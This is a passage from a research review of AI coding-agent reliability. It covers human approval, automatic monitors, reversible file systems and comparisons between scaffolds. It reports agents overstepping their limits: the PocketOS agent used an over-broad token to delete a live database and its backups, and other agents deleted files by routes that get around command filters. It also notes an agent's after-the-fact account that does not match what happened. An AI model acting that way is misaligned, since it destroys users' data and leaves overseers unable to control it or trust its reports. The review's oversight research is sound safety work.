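The best data from 2026 mostly describe users of Anthropic's Claude Code, so they don't show whether the systems in the 2025 survey have changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds.

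New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it could not see safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system. At that rate, a run with a few hundred actions may well include one that can't be undone.

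In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, on most individual and team plans, a model would by default review each action in place of the user. The model lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

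### What reviewers look at

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks.

Before the agent started work, the developers set limits, such as lists of things it must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work and spent more effort reviewing the result. The review was hard because there was so much code and they hadn't written it. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

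To save time, many developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of the changes. They also tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

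These shortcuts make human review less independent than it appears, because the agent often wrote the plan, tests and summary as well as the code, and the same misunderstanding may affect all four. But the interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed, and one developer did read every line.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested human review more directly by giving 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but often missed those that passed the checks and remained confident in the work. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

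Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

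*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action sometimes doesn't contain what a reviewer needs to know. An agent might ask to read a customer list and, ten minutes later, to email a file to a supplier. Either request could be reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only the second may not realise that the file contains the customer list.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

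In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The overlap in these results suggests that a person rarely catches what the automatic check misses. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than auto mode alone.

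The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests start to approve them without reading. (Some of the fall may have another cause, since people who click without reading also get through more requests.)

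Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked safe commands, and a check that blocked every command would catch every unsafe one. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which fits with many people not reading them closely.

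People did better in an experiment with plainer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

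| How the group made decisions | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user approves or refuses every action | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | about 40% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every one that went ahead had a person's approval. The rules worked badly for a similar reason. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes later. In the group with rules, users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead when asked about them.

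Some of those approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, written in everyday language with the amounts and recipients shown. Shorter sessions and clearer requests may explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

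Sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. If the first guard refers 80% of dangerous actions and an alert reviewer catches 90% of those, the system stops 72% of dangerous actions. If the second guard refers every dangerous action but a tired reviewer catches 20% of them, the system stops 20%. The paper relies on modelling rather than a study of real reviewers, so the point at which extra referrals become harmful is unknown.

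Human approval may work better when agents ask for it less often, about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. They may read plans more carefully, though they also have more reasons to object to a plan. Reviewers can also change an action instead of only accepting or refusing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who edits the details of an action before it goes ahead.

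### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

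Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* gives Crane's account of the cause. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to solve this with an access token that was intended for a limited purpose but gave it broad powers over the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. With a single request, the agent deleted a storage volume containing both the live data and its backups. The newest remaining backup was months old.

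Several limits were missing, any of which could have reduced the damage.

| Missing limit | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| A token restricted to its intended purpose | Railway would have refused the request |
| Separate access for staging and live systems | The agent could have deleted only test data |
| Human approval for deletions | Someone would have had a chance to stop it |
| Backups stored elsewhere | PocketOS could have restored recent data |

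Crane complained that Railway did not even require anyone to type "DELETE" to confirm. Such a step might not have helped, because an agent can type the word too. Approval limits an agent only if it comes through a channel the agent cannot use.

News reports gave a lot of attention to the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, which the model wrote afterwards when the company asked for an explanation. The confession may be plausible, but it is not a record of what caused the action. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, yet the confession it quotes includes the statement that nobody had asked for any deletion. Most of the public details come from Crane, who had already contacted lawyers. The accounts agree that one request destroyed the data and the backups without any confirmation, which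 is enough to identify the missing limits even without knowing why the agent made the request.

Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a similar case from 2025, in which Replit's agent erased databases. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Separate access for the two databases would have prevented that mistake from affecting the live data.

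### Undoing changes instead of approving them

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss or leak that nobody could fully reverse. People mostly report serious or strange accidents, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes, and the reports can't show how often accidents happen.

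Weak limits in the scaffold contributed to 218 of the reports, and the model's own errors contributed to 168. Many reports had several causes. Some scaffolds block particular commands, but an agent can often get the same result another way. If a filter blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with a short Python program.

For the same reason, a person can approve a command without knowing its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain anything. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's home directory, because `~` is also shorthand for that directory. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports another such accident. Junctions are folders that point to other folders, so the text of a command may not show which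 files it will affect.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and go back to an earlier state. The user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. Since nobody can undo leaking a secret, YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

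With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from the user. However, the test of harmful side effects was small and designed by the system's own developers, and the final review still depends on a person noticing the problem.

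YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer, so it could not have restored the PocketOS database, which was on Railway's servers. To make such a database recoverable, the cloud provider would have to delay permanent deletion for a few days, much as the shop holds each refund for an hour.

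## Measured reliability and comparisons between designs

An agent's success rate doesn't show how it fails, and engineers need to know that to decide how tightly to limit it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from success rate, using twelve metrics in four groups.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

| Dimension | What the tester does | What the metrics compare |
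|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task several times | The outcomes, the kinds of action, the order of the actions and the cost |
| Robustness | Rephrases the request, makes tools fail, or changes field names and data formats | The success rate under each change and the normal success rate |
| Predictability | Asks the agent after each run how confident it is | The stated confidence and the actual results, in three ways |
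| Safety | Has a model look for broken rules in the record of each run | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The main consistency metric uses p, the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Agent A from the first section succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Agent B always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

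The formula rescales the probability that two runs of a task have the same outcome. That probability is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 for Agent A. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues estimate p from only five runs, which makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. On average, Agent A would score 0.49 in their test, and the agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.20.

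To test how robust a shop's agent is to rephrasing, a tester might replace "I would like a refund for order 12345" with "need my money back for 12345 pls". If the agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60%, its robustness is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

Two of the predictability metrics measure calibration and discrimination separately, and the third, based on the Brier score, reflects both. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every run and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. For that, it also needs discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence after successful runs than after failed ones.

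The safety score is 1 minus the risk, as defined in the previous section, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of runs and one with the most serious violations in 1% would both score 0.99, though most businesses would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. For the same reason, it helps to look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

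### Two years of results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA. People find these questions simple, but answering them requires several steps of searching the web, reading files or running code. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer, and a program compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

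Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved more than consistency. Newer models, especially Claude models, reported confidence closer to their actual success rates. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcomes still varied a lot between runs. Agents chose a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task.

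Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On GAIA, recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were no better at identifying their individual failures. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Most models seemed to cope well with failing tools, but the test was mild. A program interrupted 20% of tool calls and, according to the published pseudocode, retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to handle. Rephrasing caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to a different search.

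The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another scaffold might give the same models a different reliability profile. The sample of 26 tasks was also small, and a language model judged the violations. Benchmark errors can distort measures of reliability as well as success, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other dimension.

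### Does enough capability make this redundant?

More capable models partly remove the need to measure consistency separately, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. At an average success rate a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value it has when every task is equally hard. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% success, but 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

The other dimensions have no such guarantee. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time with one wording may do much worse with another, and its failures in the remaining 1% may include deleting a database. Rabanser and colleagues also reply that models are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder ones.

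*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of these, so its outcome consistency on them is probably about 0.98 or higher.

Agents are still inconsistent on harder tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two runs with the same setup typically had different outcomes on 13% of the tasks. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus twice this disagreement rate, or about 0.74. On 445 easier tasks, runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash disagreed 6 to 8% of the time, for a consistency of 0.84 to 0.88. Neither study rephrased tasks or asked for confidence, so they update only the consistency results.

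### Why leaderboards mix up model and scaffold

On most leaderboards, whoever submits a result chooses the scaffold. In the main ranking for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in OpenAI's Codex. The difference could come from the models, the scaffolds or chance.

In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues described earlier, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% in the first and 34.4% in the second, the scaffold its developers had used to train it. A leaderboard using the first scaffold would rank Devstral-2 far ahead, while one using the second would show the two models nearly tied.

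*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a public leaderboard in a scaffold built for software and 34% in a general-purpose one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* also found large gaps between scaffolds running the same model on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. But different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so the gaps don't show which feature made the difference.

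The adapter that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can also affect its score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Scores also depend on prompts, step limits and the default model, which is why Rombaut left success rates out of the study of 13 scaffolds.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Liu and Han kept the model and the tasks fixed, changed the scaffold, and repeated some runs without changes. They compared Claude Code and OpenCode, which have many features, with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of the models solved. Each number comes from one run.

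| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Cost per attempt, highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.3 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 3.2 to 4.0 |

No scaffold was best for every model. Changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent unchanged, while changing the model changed 26%. On the 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 percentage points.

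Scores did differ between scaffolds for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. One likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. This ended 34 runs, and all but one failed. Yet OpenCode was the best scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, where it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

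Repeating the runs also prevented a false conclusion. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Dan and colleagues obtained similar results with three open-weight models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Changing the scaffold changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than 2 points, but Inkling's by 7.5. The task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. All three models solved most of the tasks, which left little variation for either the model or the scaffold to explain. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called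 Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger differences on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
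| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads in OpenHands and GPT leads in Pi. These scores count one run per task, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but its 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi is too large to be chance. Spending more didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

In the run records, a scaffold appears to matter most when it fails to return an error in a form the model can use. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs across two benchmarks, the final command never finished, so the model received nothing to react to. GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem by setting its own limits on most commands. The weakness in OpenHands is that it ends a run after several identical failed actions. This stopped 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text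 to insert.

These findings are compatible with Liu and Han's. In both studies, some of the large gaps coincide with a specific fault that affects some models more than others. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, which probably makes such faults more likely to ruin a run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied one task in much more depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The researchers ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored every program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

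Scores for identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. In comparisons of two combinations with three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Three runs are enough to get a better program, since the best of three rule-following runs typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single run. Checking for broken rules first was essential, because ten of the 312 runs had misused the data, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

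Smaller comparisons have the same problem. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 of 47 game-building tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex, but only ten tasks in both. It completed the other 16 in only one scaffold, and without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many of those differences the scaffold caused.

Cost differences are often large enough to be clear from a few runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, at list prices, a run on one model cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because of differences in how much repeated context the provider could reuse at a discount. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi, with comparable success rates. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished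 sooner in their developers' own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent, but cost more and succeeded slightly less often.

### Pipelines and agents on the same model

The scaffolds above all let the model choose its next step. Fewer studies compare that freedom with a fixed plan, and their results disagree.

*HALO* (2026) compares ways of using a model to design tiny optical devices. The model proposes a design, a simulator evaluates it, and the model revises it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fixed workflow succeeded more often than either of two autonomous agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a coding agent had the highest success rate, 79.8%, but the fixed workflow still achieved nearly four times as many successes per token. This suggests that a fixed workflow helps weaker models most, and that stronger models can make better use of autonomy.

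Starace (2026) expected the same pattern in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* but did not find it. Five models each attempted GAIA questions in a simple loop, in a scaffold that plans before acting, and in one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most from structure on the harder questions, with a 28-point gap between its best and worst scaffolds. The gap falls to 14 points if runs lost to a software bug count as failures, and some of it may come from the simple loop's different web tool. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, which makes the result less relevant to how people now use them.

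Other comparisons favour agents. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), agents using Qwen3-Coder succeeded more often than a prompt-based workflow with the same model. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), Qwen models had success rates 24 to 65 points higher when they could work with files in a loop than when they could only write a reply. The smallest models didn't see this gain because they couldn't reliably follow the format for calling tools.

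Adding structure to an agent can also raise its cost without improving the result. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), a simple loop and a multi-agent workflow, both using Claude Opus 5, produced the same files. The loop cost about 40% as much as the workflow, though one run of each is weak evidence.

When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and kept everything else fixed, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. With only 45 tasks, these differences could be noise.

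### The designs side by side

How a design typically fails depends partly on the model. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models the same tools, instructions and 150 tasks in a simulated computer shop. Weaker models often put information in the wrong field of a tool call. Several others searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't stock it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried another search. The strongest models mostly missed things a person would infer. GPT-5, for example, didn't classify a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived.

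A measured result therefore applies to a particular model, scaffold and kind of task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model or tool changes. Bold type in the table marks gaps where nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison.

| Design | Main source of reliability | Check it depends on | Typical failure | Evidence with the model held fixed |
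|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-plan pipeline | Narrow steps in a tested order | Gates between steps | A case the plan did not foresee | Mixed: helped weaker models in *HALO*, but agents did better on social-science code |
| Voting | Different mistakes get fewer votes than the right answer | Agreement between answers | The voters share a mistake | Beats single runs on many questions with definite answers |
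| Team of agents | Divided work and mutual review | A reviewer that notices errors | Lost information or unchecked work | Mixed: gains mainly where the work divides naturally |
| Coding agent in a minimal loop | Results from running code | Tests and error messages | A wrong patch that passes the tests | Usually as successful as elaborate scaffolds |
| Coding agent in an elaborate scaffold | The same, plus more tools and context management | Tests and error messages | The same, plus scaffold faults that affect certain models | Small average effect on success, with costs up to several times higher |
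| Reasoning model | Habits learned in training | The reward used in training | Reward hacking, or errors the reward missed | Large gains on checkable tasks for R1 and small models; **no controlled comparison for the newest models** |
| Agent with human approval | A person stops harmful actions | The reviewer's attention | Approval without careful reading | Experiments on how many bad actions people stop; **no controlled comparison of long-term results with and without approval** |
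| Pipeline, coding agent and human approval combined | Several different checks | Checks that miss different errors | All the checks miss the same error | **No controlled comparison of the whole combination with its parts** |
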